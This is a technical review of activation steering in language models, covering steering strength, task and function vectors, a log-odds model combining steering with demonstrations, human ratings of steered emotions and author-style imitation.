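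The query changes with each new token. A further result is that the same shift still matches the prompt if the query changes only in certain directions. Otherwise, the error is at most proportional to the query's distance from the set of queries those directions allow. Longer prompts and more steered tokens can shrink this set. In measurements on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the error was very small inside the set and grew outside it. It also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens. A long prompt, such as three sample abstracts, should therefore be harder to imitate with one fixed shift than a short instruction.

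### One token, five tokens or the whole reply

The theorem's shift depends on the prompt and query, so Zhu and Zhu used ordinary mean-difference vectors for their experiments on behaviour. These vectors pointed partly in the same direction as the theorem's shifts. The theorem therefore motivates the experiments but does not explain their results.

In their method, Prefix Steering, the software steers the last token of the prompt, and sometimes the first few generated tokens, and then stops. They compared spans of one and five tokens with steering throughout the reply, on two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. The five tasks were:

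- refusing harmful requests;
- replying with positive sentiment;
- replying politely;
- ending a maths solution with the answer in a LaTeX box;
- ending it with the answer in plain text.

A language model judged whether each reply showed the wanted behaviour. The researchers measured lost ability by accuracy on the maths problems for the two answer formats, and on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, for the other tasks. They ran everything with both plain addition and COAST, which turns the activation to a chosen angle from the vector without changing the activation's length.

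Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the behavioural effect of steering the whole reply, and it usually reduced accuracy less. In one example, a shift at the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it then refused a request for drug synthesis instructions without further steering. In the maths tasks, a shift applied before the reasoning changed the format of the final line. Steering the whole reply had a stronger effect in some settings, as did some schedules that vary the strength by token, but neither approach consistently improved both behaviour and accuracy.

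A shorter span can partly make up for its length with a larger λ. Under the same fixed-state assumptions, the single-token strength that best matches weaker steering of several tokens is

λ(one token) = λ(many tokens) × total attention weight on the many / weight on the one

If the chosen token receives a twentieth of the attention that goes to all the steered tokens, λ has to be 20 times as large. When the researchers compared steering 128 tokens with steering one, the strength from this formula gave a smaller average error in the attention output than the other strengths they tried.

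Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models tend to box mathematical answers anyway, so prompting for a box is easier than prompting for plain text. If so, steering would be most useful where a request conflicts with what the model normally does. All the prompts were short instructions without demonstrations, such as "Respond politely and respectfully".

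Two design details may have favoured short spans. Each strength was ten times the one before, so the search would have missed the best setting for full steering if it lay between turns of about 6 and 45 degrees. The replies in the safety, sentiment and politeness tests were also at most 512 tokens long. Whether a single shift can maintain an author's sentence rhythm over several pages remains untested.

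### What happens as λ grows

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out the effect of λ in a simplified language model, using mean-difference vectors. In their model, a concept is a set of words. The average probability of the target words rises along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. The cost is the increase in the model's error when it predicts ordinary text. Near zero it follows

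increase in error ≈ c × λ²

where c is never negative. Halving a small λ therefore cuts the cost to a quarter.

As the steering strength λ increases, most words become more likely up to a point and then less likely. Words outside the target concept peak at a lower λ than words inside it. This suggests a useful range in which the concept is prominent but the model has not yet narrowed its vocabulary to a few words. The peak also depends on the context, so the best λ may differ between prompts. Popp and colleagues searched for the best strength separately for each text.

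When λ is very large, the model gives the same word probabilities whatever the user wrote, because the added vector is so much longer than the original activation that almost nothing of the original remains after rescaling. With a vector for joy at λ = 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

Tests on eleven real models mostly showed the same curves. In some cases, though, punctuation became the most likely next token and the output degenerated before the concept had fully appeared. The theory fits emotion and topic better than other parts of style, because no set of words corresponds to long sentences or dry understatement.

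### How human readers rated steered emotions

Automatic scores can't show whether people notice a change in tone, so Diallo and colleagues had people rate texts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. They steered the model towards six emotions at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05. Stronger steering had often badly damaged the text in preliminary trials. They used 19 prompts, such as "Write a letter to your parents", and generated 48 texts from each.

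The researchers recruited 227 people and kept 190 native English speakers, after excluding people who failed a test of recognising emotion in text or finished suspiciously fast. Ten people rated the texts for each prompt in random order, scoring each text from 0 to 7 for each of the six emotions and for comprehensibility. The study produced over 7,000 ratings.

The table gives the average rating of the target emotion without steering and at the highest strength. It also gives three effect sizes (partial eta squared, where 0 means no effect and larger values mean a factor explains more of the variation).

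| Emotion | Rating at λ = 0 | Rating at λ = 0.35 | Effect of target emotion | Effect of strength | Effect of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.616 | 0.291 | 0.238 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.540 | 0.113 | 0.179 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.618 | 0.223 | 0.125 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.396 | 0.068 | 0.098 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.461 | 0.097 | 0.117 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

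The effect sizes in the paper's abstract measure how much a rating, such as the one for disgust, depended on which emotion the researchers steered towards. They do not measure the effect of raising λ, which was much smaller for disgust and fear.

Even the strength column can mislead, because it averages over all six vectors. Part of joy's 0.223 comes from joy falling under the other vectors, for example from 2.49 to 0.06 as steering towards disgust increased. The last column is more relevant to users because it shows whether the effect of strength depended on the emotion chosen. By every measure, disgust responded strongly and surprise hardly at all.

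Comprehensibility changed little up to a λ of about 0.15 and then declined, at a rate that depended on the emotion. Under steering towards disgust, comprehensibility fell from 5.83 without steering to 5.70 at 0.15 and 2.77 at 0.35. Diallo and colleagues therefore recommend moderate strengths of around 0.15. At that setting the emotions were still mild, with disgust at 1.98 and fear at 2.17 out of 7. The value of 0.15 also applies only to steering at all 32 of the model's layers, where the shifts could add up to 4.8 times a typical single-layer vector if they all pointed the same way.

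Readers also noticed emotions that the steering didn't target. Steering towards anger raised disgust from 0.70 to 2.68, and sadness rose too. Steering changed the content as well as the tone. When asked to describe a typical family's day in the 1980s, the model steered towards anger at a strength of 0.2 wrote about parents who couldn't afford new clothes or a washing machine. Without steering, it wrote about a father with an office job and a family that played board games.

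The researchers compared average human ratings with average scores from an automatic emotion classifier at each of the eight strengths. The correlations were 0.985 for disgust, 0.973 for fear, 0.971 for sadness, 0.813 for joy, 0.758 for anger and 0.157 for surprise, with a mean of 0.776. The abstract describes this mean as agreement about text quality, but it was calculated from ratings of emotional intensity. The evidence for agreement about quality is that human and automatic comprehensibility scores began to fall at about the same λ. Each correlation uses only eight pairs of averages, so it shows that the human and classifier curves have similar shapes but doesn't show that the classifier can replace a reader for a single text. Individual readers often disagreed, but averages over ten readers were fairly reliable for every emotion except surprise.

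### A tuning procedure

The following procedure combines the safeguards in these studies:

1. Set aside tuning prompts and test prompts, neither of which played any part in computing the vector. Zhu and Zhu used 50 examples for tuning.
2. Choose candidate layers and durations. Zhu and Zhu tried nine depths, from 10% to 90% of the model.
3. For each candidate, raise λ from zero until the text breaks down or stops depending on the prompt. Steps of a few degrees are safer than factors of ten.
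4. Generate full replies at each setting and score style and coherence separately.
5. Plot style against coherence, with one point per setting, and drop every setting that another one beats on both.
6. Apply a rule fixed in advance, such as the strongest style that keeps coherence above a minimum.
7. Run the chosen setting once on the test prompts, next to the unsteered model.

A person or a model should score coherence by reading the replies. Izawa and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, fell by no more than 0.5% for five of their six personas, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. Perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the unsteered model, did not reliably track this loss of coherence either.

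The minimum in step 6 affects the result considerably. Applied to the human ratings from Diallo and colleagues, two possible minimums give these choices:

| Emotion | Keep 90% of unsteered comprehensibility | Keep 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | λ = 0.25, rating 4.03 | λ = 0.30, rating 4.50 |
| Anger | λ = 0.20, rating 2.34 | λ = 0.30, rating 3.36 |
| Disgust | λ = 0.15, rating 1.98 | λ = 0.20, rating 3.21 |

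No single value of λ works for all three emotions, and steering the model to express disgust clearly makes its text less readable than steering it to express fear clearly.

Choosing these settings on the test prompts would make the result look better than it is. Nelwan and Wicaksono measured this error by picking the best three layers once on separate tuning questions and once on the test questions. For most traits, the gain from steering differed by half a percentage point or less between the two choices. For one trait with only eight usable test questions, the gain was 14.9 points when they chose on the test questions and 11.1 when they chose on the tuning questions.

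## Why a vector can replace some demonstrations

When a prompt contains demonstrations, attention carries information from them to the token where the answer begins and changes that token's activation. If the useful part of this change is similar for every question, we should be able to record it once and insert it into runs without demonstrations. Two groups showed in 2023 that this works for simple word tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Unlike styles, these tasks have right answers, so it is easy to measure how much of the demonstrations' effect a vector keeps.

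### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should continue with "Yellow". They extracted and tested a vector in four steps:

1. They swapped the question for an unrelated one, so that the prompt ended in "Plum →". This kept information about corn out of the vector.
2. They ran the prompt and recorded the activation of the last arrow at a middle layer. This activation is the task vector.
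3. They started a new run on "Corn →" alone, without demonstrations.
4. At the same layer, they overwrote the arrow's activation with the task vector and let the remaining layers finish.

In the second run, the model can get information about the task only from the vector. Across 18 tasks and seven models, the method kept about 80–90% of the models' accuracy with demonstrations. With neither demonstrations nor a vector, the models reached only 10–20%.

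The vector could even override demonstrations. Given examples of turning verbs into the past tense, a model normally continued correctly 96% of the time. When the researchers inserted the vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced that form 95% of the time. In another test, the examples showed the next letter of the alphabet, but the vector came from a capitalisation task. The model capitalised the letter 77% of the time.

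Every answer in these experiments was a single token, and Hendel and colleagues note that more complex tasks may need more than one vector. Their method also replaces an activation, whereas steering adds a vector to it.

### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) averaged the last token's activation over many prompts with demonstrations of opposites. They then added this average at layer 12 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, when its prompt had no demonstrations. The model gave the right opposite 24% of the time.

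An average activation contains much besides the task, so the researchers looked for the attention heads that carry the task information:

1. For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over prompts with correct demonstrations of one task.
2. They shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer showed the task.
3. They ran the shuffled prompt with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
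4. They repeated this for every head, averaged the gains over all tasks and kept the heads with the largest gains. In GPT-J, they kept 10 of 448.
5. They added up the average outputs of these heads for one task. The sum is that task's function vector.

They added the vector to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks.

| Model | No demonstrations | Same, with vector | Shuffled demonstrations | Same, with vector |
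|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly with ten proper demonstrations, so the vector recovered 57.5% of that performance. The vector did much better with shuffled demonstrations, probably because these still show what an answer should look like. This suggests that demonstrations convey both a rule and a format, and that the vector replaces the rule better than the format.

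Function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "The word 'x', means" with the opposite of the word 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55% of the time with it. The vector for translating single words into French sometimes made the model continue the whole sentence in French, which is close to what a style vector has to do.

The vectors did worse on tasks with two steps. With ten demonstrations, GPT-J could pick the last verb in a list and put it into the past tense 89% of the time, but with the function vector for this task it succeeded only 18% of the time. Combining vectors for simpler tasks sometimes helped. To get the capital of the last country in a list, Todd and colleagues took the vector for naming the first country's capital, added the one for copying the last item, and subtracted the one for copying the first. The combined vector scored 60%, compared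 with 32% for demonstrations. The same method scored only 7% on giving the opposite of the last word, compared with 25% for demonstrations.

### The same answer from a different activation

A function vector does not seem to work by recreating the activation that demonstrations produce. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this on English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model and past tenses in a Qwen model. At the layer where they added the vector, they measured how far the last token's activation moved when they replaced shuffled demonstrations with correct ones. The vectors that worked were 26 times as long as the median movement in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen. Vectors shortened to the length of that median movement had almost no effect.

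Overwriting the activation at that one layer with the activation from the correct prompt also did little, producing less than 2% of the gain from overwriting that layer and every later one. The full-length vectors produced 82% of that gain in Llama and 54% in Qwen.

This seems to contradict the success of task vectors, which also overwrite one activation at one layer. The choice of layer may explain the difference. Hendel and colleagues chose the layer where overwriting worked best, while Shih and colleagues chose early layers where function vectors had a strong effect. At those early layers, the last token may not yet hold much information about the task. The result shows that a steered model can give the demonstrated answers without being in the state that demonstrations would have put it in, so it may react differently to whatever comes next. Zhu and Zhu's attention theorem doesn't rule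 this out, because it holds the rest of the model fixed. The result covers only two combinations of model and task, so it doesn't show how common such oversized vectors are.

### What a single vector can represent

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) later tested more kinds of task. It computed vectors as mean differences between prompts with and without demonstrations, for 12 tasks on six models of 7 to 9 billion weights. With the best layer and strength for each, the vectors scored 82–98% on past tenses, 85–100% on plurals, and 3–39% on spelling a word backwards. On naming the category a word belongs to, scores ranged from 9% on one Llama model to 90% on one Gemma model.

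Much of this variation depended on how well the model already did each task without demonstrations or steering. The better it did, the better steering worked, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect existing abilities and do not teach new ones. This suggests that a style vector should work better for a register the model already writes well than for one that was rare in its training data.

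Some demonstrations define a task the model has to work out from the examples, such as a new numerical function. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that function vectors and in-context vectors failed to represent such functions in small models trained on regression problems. A weighted sum of the attention heads' outputs in each layer, with learned weights, worked better. So part of the failure came from how the earlier vectors were computed, although the new method still adds a separate vector at every layer.

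Vectors can also pick up the format of the demonstrations. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same relation, such as opposites, from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The two vectors were nearly at right angles. In one example, which steered Llama 3.1 70B towards the opposite of "salty", the vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in those prompts began with one.

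The researchers then chose heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation across formats. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 49 points when they came from open-ended prompts and 35 points when they came from multiple-choice prompts. These vectors transferred better between formats but usually had a weaker effect when the format stayed the same. If the sample texts for a style vector share a layout, such as a heading or a list, the vector may encode that layout too.

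### A vector as one blended demonstration

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration blended from all the original ones. They derive this for a simplified transformer, then use it to predict that vectors will fail on a particular kind of task.

In their simplified model, one demonstration that maps x to y gives the rule

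output = y × (x · query)

where x · query is a single number. Every output is therefore a multiple of y. Now suppose a task runs in both directions, so that some input p must give q and q must give p. Both p and q would have to be multiples of the same vector, say p = c·q. Applying the rule to both sides gives q = c·p = c²·q, so c is either 1 or −1. A single blended demonstration can thus handle two-way tasks only if the two items are identical or exact opposites.

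Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. Both methods did well at changing lowercase letters to capitals and capitals to lowercase. When the task was to switch each letter to the other case, demonstrations still scored 100% but the vector scored only 55%, because it produced the right letter but not reliably the right case. On translation in both directions between English and French, the vector scored 35% and demonstrations 54%. The vector also worked in practice on the two exceptions in the theory, scoring 98% on copying and 73% on opposites.

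This limit may seldom matter, because most styles require changing every text in the same direction, such as making it more formal. It would matter for a rule that depends on the input, such as answering formal questions casually and casual questions formally.

The researchers also found that the vector could replace about two demonstrations on the tasks they tested with Llama-13B. Average accuracy over five groups of tasks was 10% with neither the vector nor demonstrations, 72% with the vector alone and 73% with two ordinary demonstrations. Adding a vector to a prompt that already had four demonstrations raised accuracy from 82% to 85%.

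### Demonstrations as evidence and steering as a head start

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a formula for the combined effect of steering and demonstrations. They treat the model as if it were deciding whether a concept, such as "this speaker is interested in science", applies. In this account, demonstrations are evidence for the concept, while steering changes its prior, or how likely it was before any evidence.

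Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a factor for the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

probability = σ(log odds) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

Here N is the number of demonstrations and m is the steering strength, which earlier equations wrote as λ. Log odds of zero mean a probability of 50%. (One equation in the paper has a stray minus sign, which would make demonstrations lower the probability. The form above agrees with the paper's other results.)

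The three terms have different origins:

- **b** is the log of the prior odds, with no steering and no demonstrations. It is negative for a concept the model normally avoids.
- **γN^(1−α)** is the evidence. An ideal observer would count each demonstration equally, but earlier studies found that language models gain less from each additional one. If the nth demonstration adds A/n^α, the total for N demonstrations is about A/(1−α) × N^(1−α), and γ stands for A/(1−α).
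- **a·m** is the effect of steering. Suppose the log odds depend on the activation v through a weighted sum, w · v, plus a constant. Adding m times the vector d changes this to w · v + m(w · d). The extra part is the same whatever the prompt contained, and a stands for w · d.

The two concepts are equally likely when the log odds are zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

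If a·m + b is already zero or more, the model needs no demonstrations to reach even odds.

### An invented example

Let a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the log odds are 2m − 4 + √N. They reach zero at 16 demonstrations without steering (m = 0), at 4 with m = 1, and at 36 with m = −1. The table gives the probability that the output fits the concept.

| Demonstrations | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
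|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

A vector replaces more demonstrations when the target percentage is higher. At m = 1, reaching 50% takes 12 fewer demonstrations with the vector, and reaching 88% takes 20 fewer. This is because later demonstrations add less to the log odds (the first adds 1 and the sixteenth only 0.13), while the vector adds 2 in both cases.

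The formula also predicts sudden changes in behaviour near the crossover point. With 16 demonstrations, raising m from −0.5 to 0.5 lifts the probability from 27% to 73%. With no demonstrations, the same change lifts it from 0.7% to 5%. A vector that seems to hardly work when tested on bare prompts might therefore have a large effect once the prompt contains a few examples. A model steered away from a behaviour could also seem safe in short conversations and change abruptly in longer ones.

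### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula with sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. In each set, the persona would answer yes to half the questions. For example, a demonstration of an interest in science might pair a statement about enjoying physics documentaries with the answer yes. The main experiments used five personas that models normally avoid, including narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning.

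The researchers computed each steering vector as the mean difference in activations between contrasting answers to single questions, and applied it at one layer (layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B). They then varied the vector's strength and the number of demonstrations, from 0 to 128, with 100 random sequences for each combination. For each persona and model, they fitted four parameters, a, b, γ and α, to the average probabilities. To test the fit, they repeatedly left out about three neighbouring strengths and predicted their results.

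| Model | Correlation at held-out strengths | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation was also 0.98 on the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few demonstrations to adopt a persona. It was 0.87 for a set of personas that models adopt more readily, such as an interest in science or music. The formula also worked on a task without personas, with a correlation of 0.96. In that task, the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news.

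These results are good evidence that the effects of steering and demonstrations add up in log odds, at least on average. They are weaker evidence for the explanation in terms of beliefs. The formula has the same form as an ordinary logistic regression on m and N^(1−α), so it would fit equally well if the two effects added up for some other reason. The held-out tests used new steering strengths for a persona already in the data, so someone with a new style would have to measure its four numbers before predicting where the crossover lies.

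### Where the formula breaks down

The steering term is linear only within limits. On Llama-3.1-8B, the formula held for strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Far beyond these ranges, the probability drifted to 50%, or chance level, even with 128 demonstrations in the prompt. On another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that this model may represent the concepts non-linearly, or that their extraction method, the only one they used, failed to find the right vectors.

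The formula also treats a concept as either present or absent, but a style has many parts that can change together. For instance, *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering a model towards sadness also changed how strongly its activations indicated anger. The test used yes-or-no answers, which have no sentence rhythm or word choice, so it doesn't show that the formula would predict how closely a longer text matches a style.

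Another finding complicates the idea that a vector stores the evidence from demonstrations. For one persona on Llama-3.1-8B, Bigelow and colleagues computed vectors from prompts with different numbers of demonstrations before the final question, then scaled them all to the same length. The vectors from several demonstrations steered more weakly than the one from a single question, although their effect grew slightly with more demonstrations. The vector's direction also changed abruptly when the first demonstration was added. The researchers have no explanation for this. Once the demonstrations have established the persona, the contrast between the final answers may capture something else. Putting more examples in each prompt is therefore not a reliable way to get a stronger vector.

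One experiment also casts some doubt on whether steering acts like a prior. In the formula, the term a·m stays the same however much evidence follows. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested this with coin tosses. They computed a vector from the difference between records with 75% and 25% heads, and used it to give a model the same prediction that a real record of tosses would produce. Then they added 16 new tosses to the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the new tosses removed the vector's effect, while a neutral passage of the same length did not. An ideal observer who had seen 64 tosses would keep most of the earlier belief after seeing 16 more.

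In a third model, which replaces attention with another mechanism in three of every four layers, the vector's effect survived. The task also differs from the persona tests, because the model had to estimate a rate rather than choose between two concepts. Still, the results from the two 8-billion-weight models show that a vector can produce the same answer as demonstrations but be less resistant to new evidence. If style works the same way, a steered model could lose its style sooner than a prompted one when a user keeps writing in a different style.

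## Imitating an author: vectors compared with sample texts in the prompt

Imitating an author is the most direct test of the two methods, because both can start from the same samples of the author's writing. But the results are hard to score, because software that recognises an author's style is also affected by copied wording, topic and length.

### How software scores an imitation

An authorship classifier picks the most likely author of a text from a list. Popp and colleagues trained a small language model to tell authors apart by their abstracts, then kept the part that turns a text into a vector, called an embedding. To classify a new abstract, they found the three known abstracts with the most similar embeddings. If at least two had the same author, they chose that author. Otherwise, they chose the author of the most similar abstract. This works for new authors without retraining, as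 long as a few of their texts are available.

Other studies compare embeddings directly, without a list of authors. They use models trained to give similar embeddings to texts by the same author and different embeddings to texts by different authors. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six such models on Amazon reviews by 2,144 people. The best, a version of LUAR, placed a same-author pair closer together than a different-author pair about 96% of the time. The worst, which Tran and colleagues use under the name StyleCAV, did so 88% of the time.

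A third group of studies uses ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in two texts, even if other words come between them. Overlap between the model's output and what the author wrote for the same task counts as success, while overlap with the samples in the prompt is a sign of copying.

### What can inflate the score

A model can look like a good imitator because it copies the samples. Gupta and Ishihara gave six models from around the start of 2026 three reviews by one author and asked for a new review of a different type of product. They counted an imitation as successful if its LUAR embedding was as close to the samples as they would expect from the same author. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of cases, and no other model exceeded 2.5%. But with a simple prompt, Gemini's reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched a sample, compared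 with only 58 such matches among the original reviewers' own reviews.

A second prompt added guidance on style and a strong instruction not to copy. Gemini still produced 690 exact matches. Grok 4.1 Fast's exact matches fell from 38 to 2, and its average distance from the samples rose from 0.45 to 0.53 (a larger distance means a worse imitation). This change suggests that some of Grok's earlier similarity came from reused sentences, although the two prompts differed in several ways.

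Topic also raises the score. In the test by Popp and colleagues, abstracts written without any information about the author scored 31.0% on style accuracy, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Real abstracts by the target authors scored only 53.2%. The meaningful part of the scale is therefore roughly the 22 points between 31.0% and 53.2%. When a fine-tuned model applied an author's style to someone else's paper, accuracy fell to 0.3%, so the classifier almost never recognised an author on an unfamiliar topic.

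Length matters because a longer text gives an embedding model more evidence of style. Gupta and Ishihara therefore cut all generated texts to about the same length. Tran and colleagues instead report the length of each method's output, and these lengths differed greatly.

### Three abstracts per author

Popp and colleagues collected 1,232 AI and machine-learning papers by 203 first authors, none published after 2022, so that no modern language model could have written the abstracts. They tested the methods on one paper by each author. A second test used 328 authors whose work had not been used to train the classifier or the methods. All the methods used Qwen3-4B and an outline of the test paper.

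Besides the demonstrations and the computed vector, the researchers tried three methods that require training:

- **Predicted vector.** A small network reads embeddings of the three sample abstracts and outputs a steering vector for each layer.
- **Predicted adapter weights.** A similar network outputs small sets of extra weights for the attention components. Unlike a fixed vector, their effect depends on the activation they receive.
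- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained one set of extra weights on all the authors together. This model also had the three sample abstracts in its prompt.

Another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, compared each generated abstract with the real one and chose the better. It judged each pair twice, once in each order. The table shows style accuracy and how often GPT-OSS-20B chose the generated abstract.

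| Method | Style, 203 seen authors | Preferred | Style, 328 unseen authors | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 31.0% | 97.9% | 22.9% | 97.4% |
| Demonstrations | 28.1% | 91.5% | 18.3% | 90.2% |
| Computed vector | 34.5% | 94.3% | 26.2% | 95.1% |
| Predicted vector | 35.0% | 89.6% | 28.4% | 87.5% |
| Predicted adapter weights | 36.5% | 91.3% | 31.4% | 95.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 49.8% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 39.0% |
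| Author's real abstract | 53.2% | – | 41.5% | – |

The computed vector beat demonstrations on both style and quality in both groups of authors. At least 95.6% of the abstracts from every method stayed on topic, so off-topic abstracts don't explain the differences.

The differences in style are small in absolute terms. Among the 203 seen authors, the classifier recognised 70 with the vector, 63 with no examples and 57 with demonstrations. For unseen authors, the vector's lead over demonstrations was 7.9 points. Treating the two sets of results as independent gives a rough margin of error of about 6 points, so this lead is probably real. The vector's lead over no examples was 3.3 points, with a margin of about 7, so it could be due to chance.

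Popp and colleagues suggest that demonstrations did worse than no examples because the instruction to imitate pushed the model towards a generic style. But the fine-tuned model received the same kind of prompt and had the highest style accuracy. The samples therefore probably contained enough information, and the model without fine-tuning failed to use it. Part of the fine-tuned model's gain may have come from learning how people write abstracts in this field.

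A higher preference rate also doesn't necessarily mean a better imitation, since a perfect imitation of the real abstracts would win only half the time. A rate near 98% mostly shows that the judge likes the model's default style, and any successful imitation should lose some of that advantage. However, the fine-tuned abstracts won less than half the time, and the researchers found frequent repetition in them.

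The computed vector also used outlines of the sample papers, which were not included in the prompt with demonstrations. Popp and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the computed vector as a reference point for the trained methods, which need only the three abstracts. The predicted vector did about as well without the outlines, but it first had to be trained on other authors' work.

### Two unrelated vectors with similar scores

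The computed vector worked only in a narrow range of layers. In tuning tests at λ = 1, it scored 36.0% at layers 18 to 20, 35.0% at layers 20 to 22 and 2.5% at all 36 layers. Contrasting an author with the model's own version worked slightly better than contrasting the author with other authors, as Konen and colleagues had done, which scored 34.0% and 31.0% in the first two ranges. For the final test, the researchers used layers 18 to 20 with λ = 0.875.

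Applying the trained methods to all 36 layers did much less harm, probably because training had set how strongly they changed each layer. Predicted vectors scored 35.0% for style at all layers and 34.0% at layers 18 to 20, but restricting them to layers 18 to 20 raised the preference rate from 89.6% to 97.5%. Predicted adapter weights did better on both measures at layers 18 to 20, scoring 36.5% for style and 91.3% for preference, compared with 34.5% and 71.4% at all layers.

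At layers 18 to 20, the computed and predicted vectors for an author had an average cosine similarity between −0.03 and −0.05, as expected for unrelated vectors. Both kinds were 18% to 36% as long as the activation, but the computed vectors concentrated their effect in a few dimensions, while the predicted ones spread it over many. Similarity to a vector that works is therefore a poor test of whether a new vector will work.

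One explanation is that several directions can express an author's style. Another is that neither vector is specific to the author, and both make the text more like human writing in general. Popp and colleagues say they had no control to rule this out. The second explanation is plausible because models have recognisable styles of their own. Gupta and Ishihara trained classifiers to tell six models and human reviewers apart, with about 87% accuracy. If a model's texts form their own cluster, moving them towards human writing could bring them closer to many authors at once.

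A simple control would be to steer each abstract with another author's vector. If the score stayed at 34.5%, the gain would not depend on the individual author.

### One vector for each aspect of style

A single vector may be too crude for an author who combines, say, an informal tone with long sentences. Tran and colleagues developed Aspect-Aware Activation Steering (A3S), which computes separate vectors for different aspects of style and merges them. It is meant to rewrite a text in the style of an author's sample without changing the meaning.

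The researchers considered seven aspects and used four in their main tests: figurative language, tone, perspective and structure. The method has three steps:

1. The model rewrites the author's sample four times for each aspect, reversing that aspect and keeping the meaning. For tone, it might make a funny text serious.
2. For each aspect, the software subtracts the average activation of the four rewrites from that of the original sample.
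3. It merges the four resulting vectors into one for each layer.

The rewrites didn't always isolate the intended aspect. GPT-4.1 rated tone as the aspect that had changed most in 93.5% of the rewrites meant to change tone, but rated structure as the most changed in only 25.5% of those meant to change structure, because reorganising a text usually changes its wording and sentences as well.

A plain average would cancel numbers on which the aspects disagree. The merging method, adapted from a technique for combining the weights of different models, gives more influence to large numbers. For aspect k and position i in the vector,

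merged(i) = Σ [R(k,i) + A(k)] · s(k,i), summed over all aspects k

R(k,i) = |s(k,i)| / sum of |s(j,i)| over all aspects j

Here s(k,i) is aspect k's number at position i, and A(k) is the cosine similarity between aspect k's vector and those of the other aspects taken together. An extra step keeps only the more important half of the positions.

This example uses two invented aspect vectors, (3, 2) and (3, −1), and omits the extra step. Their average is (3, 0.5), so the second number is 17% as large as the first. Their cosine similarity is 0.61, and the formula gives about (6.7, 1.6), where the second number is 24% as large as the first. The formula therefore loses less of the signal on which the aspects disagree than averaging does.

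For every pair of aspects, the two real vectors pointed in broadly similar directions. After the researchers removed the main direction that the vectors shared, the vectors in 60% of pairs pointed in partly opposite directions. The remaining parts affected style. In a development test, reversing them lowered the StyleCAV score from 0.34 to 0.15, and leaving them out lowered it to 0.27.

However, merging helped only modestly. In another development test, the merged vector scored 0.485, compared with 0.442 for a plain average and 0.463 for figurative language alone. The shared direction is also hard to interpret. In every pair, a person wrote the original and a model wrote the rewrite, so the direction could again partly reflect the difference between human and model writing. Tran and colleagues note that it may partly reflect the model that produced the rewrites.

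### Searching for a strength for each text

A3S chooses λ separately for every text. It rejects outputs that repeat themselves or hit the length limit without a natural ending. Among the remaining outputs, it looks for the highest value of

λ × length of output / (1 + penalty)

The penalty grows as the steered model's word probabilities move away from the unsteered model's. The search starts from the average λ chosen for earlier texts. It raises λ in steps of 0.05 until the output breaks, or lowers it until the output recovers, and then makes smaller adjustments.

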